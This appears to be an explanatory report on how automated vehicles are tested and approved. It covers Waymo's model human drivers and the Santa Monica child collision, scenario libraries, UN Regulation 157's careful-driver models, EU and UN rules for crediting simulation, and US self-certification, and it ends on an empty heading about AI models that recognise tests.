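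### A model that can also make bad decisions

In 2026 Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a more ambitious model driver called ReD, for Reference Driver. Waymo (2026) says it can also represent a driver who sees a risk coming and avoids the conflict altogether.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe how the model works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The simulated driver predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, initially favouring those that follow traffic rules. It also has its own plan. As events make that plan look worse, it accumulates "surprise", and when the total reaches a threshold, it looks for a new plan. It considers only a limited number of alternatives, because people under time pressure can't consider every option.

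The team adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming car drifting across the centre line. It then tried the same settings in a third, where a car turns right into the driver's path at a junction. Testing on a situation not used for tuning is good practice. But all three situations involve only vehicles, and in each one another driver creates the emergency, so they provide little evidence of how the model would approach a street full of children.

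When the oncoming car headed straight at the driver, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. Letting the model evaluate ten times as many plans cut this to 51.6%. The higher rate matches people better. But Waymo describes ReD as a "careful and competent" driver, and the higher rate isn't obviously the right standard for one, so someone still has to decide how good the benchmark should be.

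### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is based partly on video, the girl got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

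Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo says its "peer-reviewed model" shows that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement doesn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON. Peer review of the model doesn't cover this calculation, and the statement gives only its result.

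A rough calculation shows how much depends on the approach speed. If a car travels at speed $v$, the driver takes time $t$ to start braking, and the child appears at distance $D$, the impact speed is

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a_b\,(D - vt)},$$

where $a_b$ is the braking deceleration. Suppose that the human needs one second to respond and that both brake at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity. An impact at 14 mph then means that the girl appeared about 29 feet ahead. To hit her at 6 mph, Waymo's car must have started braking about a quarter of a second sooner than the human.

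If the same human had approached at 15 mph and the girl had appeared at the same distance, the impact speed would have been about 8 mph. At 12 mph, the human would have stopped about 5 feet short of her. Slowing by 5 mph beforehand would therefore have helped more than Waymo's faster response did. These numbers are illustrative, since the true distance and response time could differ. NIEON can't show this effect because it copies the Waymo car's approach speed.

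Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University made the same objection in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off or taken another route, and so avoided the emergency stop. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release its video to show what the girl was doing before she appeared.

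NHTSA has also opened an investigation, described in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car drove with appropriate caution, given the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby. FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica* mentions a city rule of 15 mph in school zones when children are present. The NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. The car may therefore have been within the limit, but that doesn't settle whether 17 mph was sensible. The NTSB's March 2026 account doesn't yet give a probable cause.

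Waymo's claim about the impact speed may still be correct. A human driving at 17 mph might well have hit the girl harder, and a real driver might also have been looking at a phone. But a driver who had slowed down might not have hit her at all.

### Crashes and faults on public roads

Waymo's road record is better evidence of overall safety than any of these simulations because it reflects both how the cars approach a situation and how they respond to an emergency. Waymo estimates from that record that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and an independent study also found fewer crashes.

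The 82% on the road matches the share of responder crashes avoided in the Chandler study only by coincidence. The road figure compares crash rates per mile in all kinds of driving, while the simulated figure is a share of 39 roles in past fatal crashes. Both suggest that the software is good at avoiding harm, but neither can be used to confirm the size of the other. The 93% reduction in injury risk is a third, separate measure.

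Crash rates also depend on which crashes are counted. Waymo estimates that the change in speed was less than 1 mph in 43% of the crashes it reports to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to confirm a prediction about deaths based on fatal crashes, since human drivers would cause only about three fatal crashes over the same distance.

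Public roads have also exposed faults that the collision tests weren't designed to find. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and Waymo issued a recall. On the day of the Santa Monica collision, the NTSB announced an investigation of such incidents in Austin, Texas, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Education Week (2026) mentions a school district that told its bus drivers to take extra care when a Waymo is near a stop. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported that the Teamsters union, which wants Waymo's permit suspended, alleged that the cars kept passing buses after the recall.

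A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits and injures nobody, so it could match NIEON perfectly while breaking a law that protects children. The collision avoidance programme also starts each test with another road user's surprising action, whereas here Waymo's car makes the mistake. Waymo has other methods for finding its own errors, including replays of recorded driving, but even a perfect replay reveals this fault only if someone has set the test to count passing a stopped school bus as a failure.

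### When one company owns the car, the simulator and the benchmark

Waymo designs the software, runs the simulator, builds the model driver and chooses how fast that driver responds. This doesn't make its results wrong, and Waymo has published far more about its methods than it had to. But small choices can decide the comparison. By the Santa Monica calculation, a model human who responded a quarter of a second faster would have hit the girl at the same speed as Waymo's car did.

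Aviation usually separates these jobs. The maker of an automatic landing system can't adjust the official wind models after seeing its results, and outside organisations checked the simulated encounters for ACAS Xa. Waymo's closest equivalent is the outside firm that reconstructed the Chandler crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for. That protects against reconstructions that favour Waymo, but Waymo did all the later work itself.

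The ReD work is somewhat more open. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, and says it is working with regulators and SAE towards agreement on model drivers. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, but academics elsewhere can now test the model against their own data on human drivers. They can't use that code to run Waymo's car through the same situations, so they still depend on Waymo for the car's results in any comparison.

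Waymo also decides which comparisons to publish. It released the 14 mph figure five days after the collision, before investigators had reached any conclusion. If a company calculates such a figure after every crash but publishes only the favourable ones, the published figures will make its cars look safer than they are, even if the model is accurate. A regulator could require companies to report the result for every crash above a certain severity, with the model's response time fixed in advance.

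Real crashes could also test the simulator. In Santa Monica, the car's sensors and a school camera recorded the crash. An independent team could give the simulator the scene up to the moment the girl appeared and check whether the simulated car also hits her at just under 6 mph.

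## Scenario libraries for automated vehicles and how coverage is argued

Waymo compiled a set of more than 13,000 emergencies for testing its cars. A catalogue of traffic situations like this is called a *scenario library*, and it usually gives a range of speeds, distances and other values for each situation. Developers use these libraries to argue *coverage*, meaning that their tests include every kind of situation the car must handle within its operational design domain. They need to argue this separately from the test results, because a car can pass every test in a library that covers very little.

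### From a sentence to a test

*Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018) defines the three levels at which Germany's PEGASUS research project describes scenarios. A *functional scenario* is a description in words, such as "a car in the next lane pulls in ahead". A *logical scenario* turns this into a model with parameters, such as each car's speed, and gives each parameter a range or probability distribution. A *concrete scenario* fixes every value so a simulator can run it.

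One logical scenario can produce tens of thousands of concrete ones. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) gives the example of a cut-in with ten possible speeds for each of two cars, three values for time to collision, five durations and 19 rates of braking or acceleration, which makes 28,500 combinations.

*A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) describes how experts can write scenarios from accident data, standards and the car's specification, or engineers can extract them from recorded driving. Crash records show where human drivers fail, which may not be where software fails, and ordinary driving contains few emergencies. The PEGASUS method combines these sources. As *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains, engineers store the scenarios and pass criteria in a database, measure how much of the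 parameter space their tests cover, and compare the results with safety claims made in advance.

### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over all the driving for part of a motorway journey. It came into force in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties. Manufacturers need *type approval*, which means an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle type meets the rules. The amended text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

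An annex describes three critical scenarios. In a *cut-in*, another vehicle suddenly moves into the lane just ahead. In a *cut-out*, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and exposes a slower or stopped one. In the third, the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would avoid it. The annex offers two models of that driver. In both, as in Waymo's NIEON model, the driver never looks away from the road.

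| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a cut-in | 0.4 seconds after the other car's centre strays 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | As soon as the other car moves towards its path and the gap is too short |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Maximum braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 seconds | 6 m/s², or 4 m/s² when comfortable braking is enough |

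In an invented example, the automated car is driving at 60 km/h. Another car is 11 metres ahead in the next lane, at a steady 40 km/h, and starts to move sideways at 1 metre per second. The closing speed $v$ is 5.56 m/s. The other car takes 0.375 seconds to stray far enough for the first model to start perceiving the cut-in, and by then the gap is 8.9 metres. To avoid a collision, the model needs a gap of

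$$d = v\left(t_p + t_d + \frac{t_b}{2}\right) + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{a\,t_b^2}{24} \approx 10.0 \text{ metres},$$

where $t_p$ is the 0.4 seconds of perception, $t_d$ the 0.75-second delay, $t_b$ the 0.6 seconds in which braking builds up, and $a$ the maximum braking. The gap is about a metre too short. The model hits the other car while still closing at 14 km/h, so this collision counts as unpreventable.

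The second model disagrees. It responds as soon as the sideways movement begins, and even comfortable braking leaves a gap of about 2 metres.

The regulation's main text has a separate rule for cut-ins. It looks at the time to collision at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The system must avoid the collision if that time is longer than

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \approx 0.81 \text{ seconds}.$$

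With lanes 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.9 metres wide, the time in the example is 0.88 seconds. The automated car therefore has to avoid a collision that would be allowed under the first model. The annex is only guidance, and the main text also requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in. It concludes that the first model doesn't behave like a competent and careful driver and that the second seems too careful. Neither adjusts well to how urgent the situation is.

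The first model's numbers come from reasonable but rather arbitrary sources. According to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, the 0.75-second delay comes from Japanese police and court practice. The braking figure of 0.774 g comes from emergency braking tests, in which 183 drivers with safety training reached that level and 67 ordinary drivers reached 0.689 g. A World Health Organization manual uses a delay of 1 second. With that delay and the ordinary drivers' braking, the model would need 11.6 metres instead of 10.0, and more collisions would count as unpreventable.

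The choice of parameters matters as well as their values. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) points out that the regulation adopts particular parameters for its three scenarios without further consideration. For example, the cut-in rule in the regulation's main text applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed. It does not cover a driver who pulls in and then brakes, although this is fairly ordinary driving.

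### What Japan counts as foreseeable

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association treats foreseeable and preventable as two separate questions, which gives four kinds of event.

| | Preventable | Unpreventable |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | The car must avoid the collision | The car should reduce the harm |
| Unforeseeable | The industry collects such events and learns from them | Society covers the loss, for example through insurance |

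Only foreseeable scenarios are part of the safety evaluation. To identify them, analysts record traffic with roadside cameras and instrumented cars. For cut-ins, they estimate how often each combination of closing speed, distance and sideways speed occurs. Combinations that occur more often than a set threshold count as foreseeable, and the threshold depends on factors such as social acceptability. ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard developed under Japan's leadership, sets out a similar scenario-based process for motorways.

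A combination can be rare and still be certain to occur across a large fleet. Suppose a combination occurs in one in a million cut-ins and a car meets a cut-in every 10 miles. Waymo's fleet, which had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, would have met that combination about 27 times. A threshold per cut-in therefore has to become stricter as fleets grow, or the number of excused collisions will grow with them.

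The association also leaves out the stage before an emergency, such as following a vehicle whose load looks likely to fall. It considers anticipation something for manufacturers to compete on. Critics of Waymo's Santa Monica claim were concerned with this stage, because they thought the car should have slowed down before any child appeared. Regulation 157 requires anticipatory behaviour, but its three scenarios all start with another vehicle's sudden move.

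### Shared libraries and who can see them

Safety Pool, run by the University of Warwick and Deepen AI, is one of the largest shared libraries. In January 2023 it had more than 250,000 scenarios and over 500 enrolled organisations, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International (2023). The University of Warwick calls it the largest public repository of its kind, though not all of it is open to everyone. Governments, companies and academics can earn credits by submitting scenarios and spend those credits on access to other scenarios.

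The total alone doesn't show how varied the scenarios are, since nine logical scenarios like the Japanese example would produce more than 250,000 concrete ones. Safety Pool is surely more varied than that, because it covers cities, motorways and different weather. The operators also score each submission on how distinctive and valid it is, and many of the scenarios are designed to find failures. That makes the library useful for debugging, but a crash rate calculated from it would be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic.

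Europe's SUNRISE project instead designed a way to search many databases at once. It ran from September 2022 to August 2025 with a budget of €13.5 million, according to ERTICO's *SUNRISE*. CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, describes a system that lets users find safety-relevant scenarios in connected external databases and assign them to suitable test environments. The number of scenarios therefore depends on which databases are connected. The project also produced a library of open-access test cases, which outsiders can inspect without contributing their own.

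### Covering the ranges and covering the traffic

A developer can cover a parameter range by testing evenly spread values. This is a good way to find weak spots, but those values don't occur equally often in traffic. In an invented example, a developer runs the same number of tests on very close, close and distant cut-ins with two cars.

| Cut-in | Share of real cut-ins | Car A crashes | Car B crashes |
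|---|---|---|---|
| Very close | 0.1% | 30% | 10% |
| Close | 9.9% | 0% | 1% |
| Distant | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the tests | | 10% | 3.7% |
| Average weighted by real frequency | | 0.03% | 0.11% |

Car B has far fewer crashes in the tests, but on real roads it would crash more than three times as often as car A. If very close cut-ins made up 1% of the real total and close ones 9%, car B would instead be safer, with a crash rate of 0.19% compared with 0.3% for car A. The ranking therefore depends on how accurately someone has measured the frequency of very close cut-ins, the rarest and most dangerous kind.

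*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) estimates such weights from 414,770 cut-ins recorded in a University of Michigan driving programme. It combines how often a cut-in occurs with how hard it is for a simulated driver to handle, so the library can concentrate on cases that matter for safety, as the collision avoidance studies did.

Like EUROCONTROL's radar data, these recordings can miss the rarest cases. A type of cut-in that accounts for one in a million cut-ins has a 66% chance of not appearing among the 414,770 recorded.

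### Situations that nobody listed

Good weights still apply only to the situations in the library. If $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the listed situations and $u$ is everything else, the crash rate per mile is

$$R = \sum_i f(s_i)\,P(\text{crash} \mid s_i) + f(u)\,P(\text{crash} \mid u),$$

where $f$ is how often each occurs per mile. More tests of the listed situations improve the estimate of the sum and tell the developer nothing about the last term. That term can be large enough to matter. If unlisted situations arise once in 10 million miles and one in ten is fatal, they alone cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the current American rate for human drivers.

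According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the PEGASUS method aims to ensure that the relevant tests are complete. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association objects that coverage in such a scenario library depends on how much data its builders have collected, and can't guarantee anything about future events. It proposes starting from physics instead, grouping disturbances by whether they affect what the car's sensors detect, how other traffic moves, or how the car responds to the road and wind. Engineers work through each group systematically, then check the traffic scenarios against accident data from Germany, the United States and Japan.

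This is a better way to search for omissions than waiting for them to appear in recordings. But a few causes can still produce many situations, because causes combine and software can misread a scene that its sensors captured correctly. The association also shortens its list by dropping cases that look easier than ones already on it. For example, it assumes that a car that can handle a hidden vehicle nearby can also handle one further away. That assumption holds for a simple braking model but is less reliable for learned software, which can pass a hard case and fail an easier one.

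Random sampling from real traffic is a more direct answer, because unlisted situations turn up in the sample as often as they do on the road, even if nobody has thought of them. By the clean-record formula, 30 million randomly sampled miles without an unlisted situation would show with 95% confidence that such situations arise less than once in 10 million miles. That mileage is far lower than RAND's 275 million because the developer is counting unlisted situations rather than deaths. Human drivers can collect the miles, although they won't meet situations that only an automated car would cause.

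Developers can also track how quickly new types of situation appear. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method in statistics, puts the chance that the next event is of a new type at roughly

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of events recorded so far and $n_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose that a developer has recorded 100,000 conflicts, one per 1,000 miles, and that 12 types have occurred only once. The next conflict then has a 12 in 100,000 chance of being new, which means one new type about every 8 million miles.

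The answer depends on how the developer sorts events into types. If every vehicle that enters the lane counts as a "cut-in", new types will seem to stop appearing very early, even if one of them is a trailer that has come loose. Both methods also assume that future traffic will resemble the sample, which may not hold in a new city or after a new kind of vehicle becomes popular.

Monitoring after release can catch some of what remains. OICA's *UN R157* (2026), a proposal from the international association of car makers, would amend the regulation's rules on monitoring safety-relevant incidents and reporting critical ones to the approval authority. Authorities would have to share information about remedial action through a common database within 14 days. Other manufacturers could then test their own systems for a problem that one manufacturer had not anticipated.

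How much harm monitoring prevents depends on the size of the fleet and how quickly its maker corrects problems. A fleet that drives a million miles a day would encounter a once-in-10-million-miles situation about every ten days, so its maker would learn of it quickly. If the maker took another 90 days to correct the problem, the fleet would encounter the situation about nine more times. The hundred-car fleet in RAND's example drives 60,000 miles a day and would take more than five months, on average, to encounter the situation once. It would probably not encounter it again before the correction was ready.

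## European Union and United Nations rules for accepting virtual vehicle tests

A scenario library determines which situations a simulator runs, but the results also depend on how accurate the simulator is. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for checking simulators used to test vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, along a fixed route or in a car park. Before an authority accepts simulated results, it needs a *credibility assessment*, a documented judgement of whether a simulation can be trusted for a particular safety claim. The assessment covers the *virtual toolchain*, all the linked models and software the manufacturer uses to test the vehicle in simulation.

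*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the voluntary guidance on these rules from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why comparing the simulator with measurements isn't enough. Such comparisons cover a limited set of situations, partly because real-world data are hard to get. Simulators also differ too much for a single pass mark to be meaningful for all of them. The authority therefore also looks at how the manufacturer built the toolchain and who uses it.

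### Tests that simulation can't replace

The regulation lists physical tests that the authority must carry out or watch, and simulation can't replace them. Depending on where the vehicle will operate, the tests include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h and another vehicle cutting in. The authority chooses the test values, so the manufacturer can't limit the tests to conditions its simulator reproduces well.

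Ciuffo and colleagues adapt the four levels of influence from the European helicopter guidance. At the highest level, "full credit", simulation replaces the physical test. Under the EU regulation, it can presumably do so only for conditions outside the required list. That still leaves many conditions to simulate, because the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is safe throughout its operational design domain.

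The regulation suggests a safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different one. By the clean-record formula, demonstrating that rate through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death.

### A good braking model and an unchecked camera

Suppose, as an invented example, that a manufacturer wants to show that its driverless shuttle will stop for a pedestrian at dusk. The shuttle travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. It starts braking half a second after its camera detects the pedestrian, and then slows at 7 m/s². The distance it needs is

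$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 \text{ metres}.$$

The manufacturer has validated the braking model on a test track, but nobody has validated the camera model. In simulation, the camera detects the pedestrian at 30 metres and the shuttle stops about 9 metres away from them. If the real camera doesn't detect the pedestrian until 18 metres, the real shuttle hits them at about 22 km/h, even though the braking model is accurate.

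### Records, data and staff

The manufacturer must store every version of the toolchain that produced evidence for the approval, and must be able to trace each result to the version and settings used. If engineers later find a fault in the shuttle's camera model, they can identify every result it affects.

Ciuffo and colleagues suggest scoring these practices from 0 to 4 on a NASA scale. A toolchain that is nearly identical to its previous version scores 4 for continuity, and one with major changes scores 1. Replacing the camera model with a much better one would therefore lower the score. The continuity score is a reasonable measure of experience with the toolchain but a poor guide to accuracy.

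The manufacturer also has to document the data it used to adjust and validate the models, and show that the data cover the functions it is simulating. Braking tests, for example, provide no evidence about the camera. Measurement errors also matter because a model fitted to the data can reproduce them. If the track equipment overstates every stopping distance by half a metre, the model will too.

The competence rules cover both the people who validate the toolchain and those who use it. On one NASA scale, an engineering or science degree earns 1 point, while extensive experience with the specific simulation earns 4. An engineer new to the shuttle's toolchain might not realise that its camera model was built for daylight.

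The regulation is unclear about how far the authority can question the staff's competence. It says the authority "may not substitute its judgment" on this "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this means the authority must form its own view, but the drafters may have meant that it can't overrule the manufacturer.

### Stating the limits

The manufacturer must explain its modelling assumptions and list the scenarios it used for validation, with the limits of each parameter. The assessment then defines the conditions in which the manufacturer may use the toolchain as evidence. In the example, the braking model might be valid from 10 to 60 km/h on wet and dry roads, but the camera model only in daylight. The whole simulated dusk test would then be an extrapolation, even if the manufacturer had tested the brakes thoroughly.

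The amount of scrutiny depends on how much harm a wrong result could cause and how strongly the simulation influences the safety decision. In the table that Ciuffo and colleagues adapt from NASA, influence is greatest when there is no test data for the real system or a similar one and no other credible analysis. The dusk test should get a full assessment because an error could kill someone and the manufacturer has no real camera data for those conditions.

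### Checking the software and comparing it with the vehicle

*Verification* means checking that the software solves its equations correctly. If the braking simulation updates ten times a second, the shuttle moves 1.4 metres between updates. Engineers can rerun it with shorter time steps until the stopping distance no longer changes noticeably.

They also vary the inputs to see which matter most. Weakening the brakes by 10% adds about 1.5 metres to the shuttle's stopping distance, while shortening the detection distance by 10% leaves 3 metres less room to stop, so the camera deserves more attention than the brakes.

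The manufacturer then validates the simulation by comparing it with the real vehicle. It chooses what to measure and has to justify the difference it will tolerate. For a camera model, Ciuffo and colleagues suggest starting with standard test charts that reveal errors in colour, sharpness and lens flare. Engineers can then compare the contrast between lane markings and the road in real and simulated scenes. Finally, they run the detection software on both sets of images. This last comparison matters most for the shuttle, because a simulated image can look realistic and still make the pedestrian too easy to detect.

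Some simulations skip the sensor data and give the driving software a list of nearby objects. This can be adequate for testing which manoeuvre the software chooses, but not for testing whether the shuttle would overlook a pedestrian in plain view. Where perception is critical, the guidance calls for the most detailed sensor models.

A toolchain can be inaccurate even if each model in it is accurate. Suppose the real camera takes 0.2 seconds longer to deliver its images than the toolchain assumes. The camera and braking models could both pass their own tests, but the real shuttle would travel 2.8 metres further before braking than the simulated one. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore recommend validating the complete toolchain as well. Engineers first replay a recorded drive in simulation and compare the sensor data and detected objects with those from the real drive. They then let the driving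 software control the simulated vehicle.

The method of comparison can hide such a delay. Ciuffo and colleagues advise lining up the real and simulated recordings in time, for instance from the moment each signal reaches a set level. Lining up two braking curves this way removes any constant delay between them. Engineers can still find the delay by separately comparing when braking begins, which the regulation lists as a possible measure.

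Significance tests have a different weakness, because they treat the model as accurate unless the data clearly contradict it. If $N$ track tests have an average of $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, and the simulation predicts $\mu_0$, the test uses

$$t = \frac{(\bar{x}-\mu_0)\sqrt{N}}{s}.$$

Suppose the simulated stopping distance is one metre too short and the track results have a standard deviation of one metre. With five track tests, the $t$ statistic is typically about 2.2, below the 2.8 needed to reject the model at the 5% level. With 20 tests, it is typically about 4.5, and only 2.1 is needed. A manufacturer that runs fewer tests is therefore more likely to pass. An authority could avoid this by requiring the whole confidence interval for the error to lie within a stated tolerance.

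### Turning uncertainty into a safety margin

The manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure, and work out its combined effect on the results. If the uncertainty is large enough, the manufacturer must add a safety margin.

Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer now tests the real camera at dusk. It detects pedestrians at 24 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The stopping distance has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. On average, the shuttle stops 3.3 metres short of the pedestrian, and the standard deviation of that gap is

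$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 1.53 \text{ metres}.$$

If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the shuttle fails to stop in time in about 1.6% of cases. Limiting its speed to 47 km/h would reduce that share to about 0.03%. Making the braking perfectly consistent would hardly help, because the standard deviation would fall only to 1.50 metres.

The regulation also distinguishes random variation from lack of knowledge. More dusk tests would improve the estimate of the average detection distance, but they wouldn't make the camera more consistent. The regulation sets no minimum safety margin, so the manufacturer and the authority have to decide whether 1.6% is acceptable.

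### The simulation handbook

The manufacturer collects this evidence in a "simulation handbook" and gives it to the authority. The authority must review the documents and may run physical tests to check the complete toolchain. The credibility rules don't require the manufacturer to publish the handbook, so other researchers may be unable to check it.

Ciuffo and colleagues describe a method that scores six aspects of credibility from 0 to 3 and reports the lowest, average and highest scores. If the shuttle's original toolchain scored 0 for validation, 2 for uncertainty and 3 for everything else, the average would still be 2.3, and only the lowest score would show that something important was missing. The guidance sets no general pass mark. The manufacturer must justify a target level and agree it with the authority, so two authorities could reasonably reach different decisions about the same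 toolchain.

After vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must notify the authorities of critical events without delay and report every year on how the vehicles perform. The annual report must show that this performance is consistent with the pre-sale safety assessment. If the shuttles often brake later at dusk than the simulation predicted, the manufacturer may discover the camera problem before anyone is hurt.

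### The 2026 change for automated parking

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, mainly for vehicles that park themselves, but left the credibility assessment unchanged. Manufacturers could previously register only 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type per year in the EU, and the Commission intends to lift that limit for automated parking first.

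The new requirements cap the speed of automated parking at 30 km/h, and the vehicle must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. At 30 km/h, the example shuttle would need about 9 metres to stop instead of 21, so errors in its camera model would be less dangerous.

To test this, the authority has the manufacturer place the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight kinds of position, including behind a bend and on a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. Passing the test is therefore little evidence that the system can detect anyone smaller.

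The amendment also extends the manufacturer's safety management duties to its arrangements with every organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the system. This could matter when an outside supplier provides a camera model.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, both on automated driving. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. The global regulation also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States.

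According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must have an audited *safety management system*, meaning the procedures they use to manage safety from development until the vehicle leaves service. They must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and they must show that their test environments are credible. After launch, they must monitor the vehicles and report on their safety.

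The manufacturer's safety case brings this evidence together. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the American law firm Sidley, quotes the draft global regulation's requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means the automated driving system. The draft set no numerical performance limits, so much depends on how well the authority can judge a safety case.

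Authorities can also run *confirmatory tests* to check the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanation of these tests that the European Commission proposed in April 2026. Assessors would choose scenarios with the safety case in mind, including some at the edge of the operational design domain or outside it. The tests could be virtual if the toolchain is suitable.

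A virtual test on the manufacturer's own toolchain could confirm that the shuttle's software behaves as reported, but it would repeat any error in the camera model. An assessor who doubts the camera model needs a physical test at dusk.

In-service data could also give earlier warnings than crash counts. A European Commission study, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test possible warning signs. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The measure is useful for finding situations to investigate, but it doesn't give a crash rate.

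### What authorities still have to settle

Regulation 185 was still a draft on 30 July 2026, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), although UN News expected it to take effect in about a month. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so the earliest possible adoption is at the end of January 2027.

The detailed guidance may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A May 2026 draft, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers ways to assess a simulation's credibility but adds no new obligations.

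France held a workshop on 7 May 2026 about virtual testing across UN vehicle rules, not only those for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills among the points that still needed agreement. The shuttle's approval would depend on these points, so one authority might accept the 1.6% failure rate at 50 km/h while another might insist on the lower speed.

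Most participants wanted to base the general rules on the new regulation for automated driving and keep virtual testing as an alternative to physical testing. Any weakness in the credibility rules could therefore affect other kinds of vehicle approval.

The new regulation also has gaps. The United Kingdom has found that some requirements have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Japan has raised the problem of *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Engineers can't easily explain or reproduce such a system's decisions. The system may also produce no list of detected objects to compare with the simulation, which would make the shuttle's camera problem harder to isolate.

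### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards and don't need type approval before sale. According to Sidley, the United States had no federal regulation on automated driving comparable to the EU's as of March 2026. Federal safety standards must also be specific and objective, which makes it hard to turn a flexible safety case into a standard.

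| | Who judges the safety evidence before sale | Status of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The approval authority | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | The approval authority | In the objection period from July 2026 |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Depends on national law | Each country decides whether and how to use it |
| United States, federal | The manufacturer | Voluntary guidance, which NHTSA is updating |

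American officials helped write the global regulation, but it doesn't change US law by itself. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its own rules. China told the UN working group that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed requirements.

NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July 2026 and plans to take comments until July 2027. Its proposed topics include safety cases and "advanced testing methodologies". A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would give NHTSA more authority over automated vehicles and is meant to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

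Under the current US federal system, the shuttle's manufacturer could use the same unvalidated camera model without justifying it to NHTSA before sale. NHTSA can investigate after a crash, as it did in Santa Monica, but by then the pedestrian has already been exposed to any camera failure the simulation missed.

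## OpenAI's simulated deployments, and AI models that recognise a test

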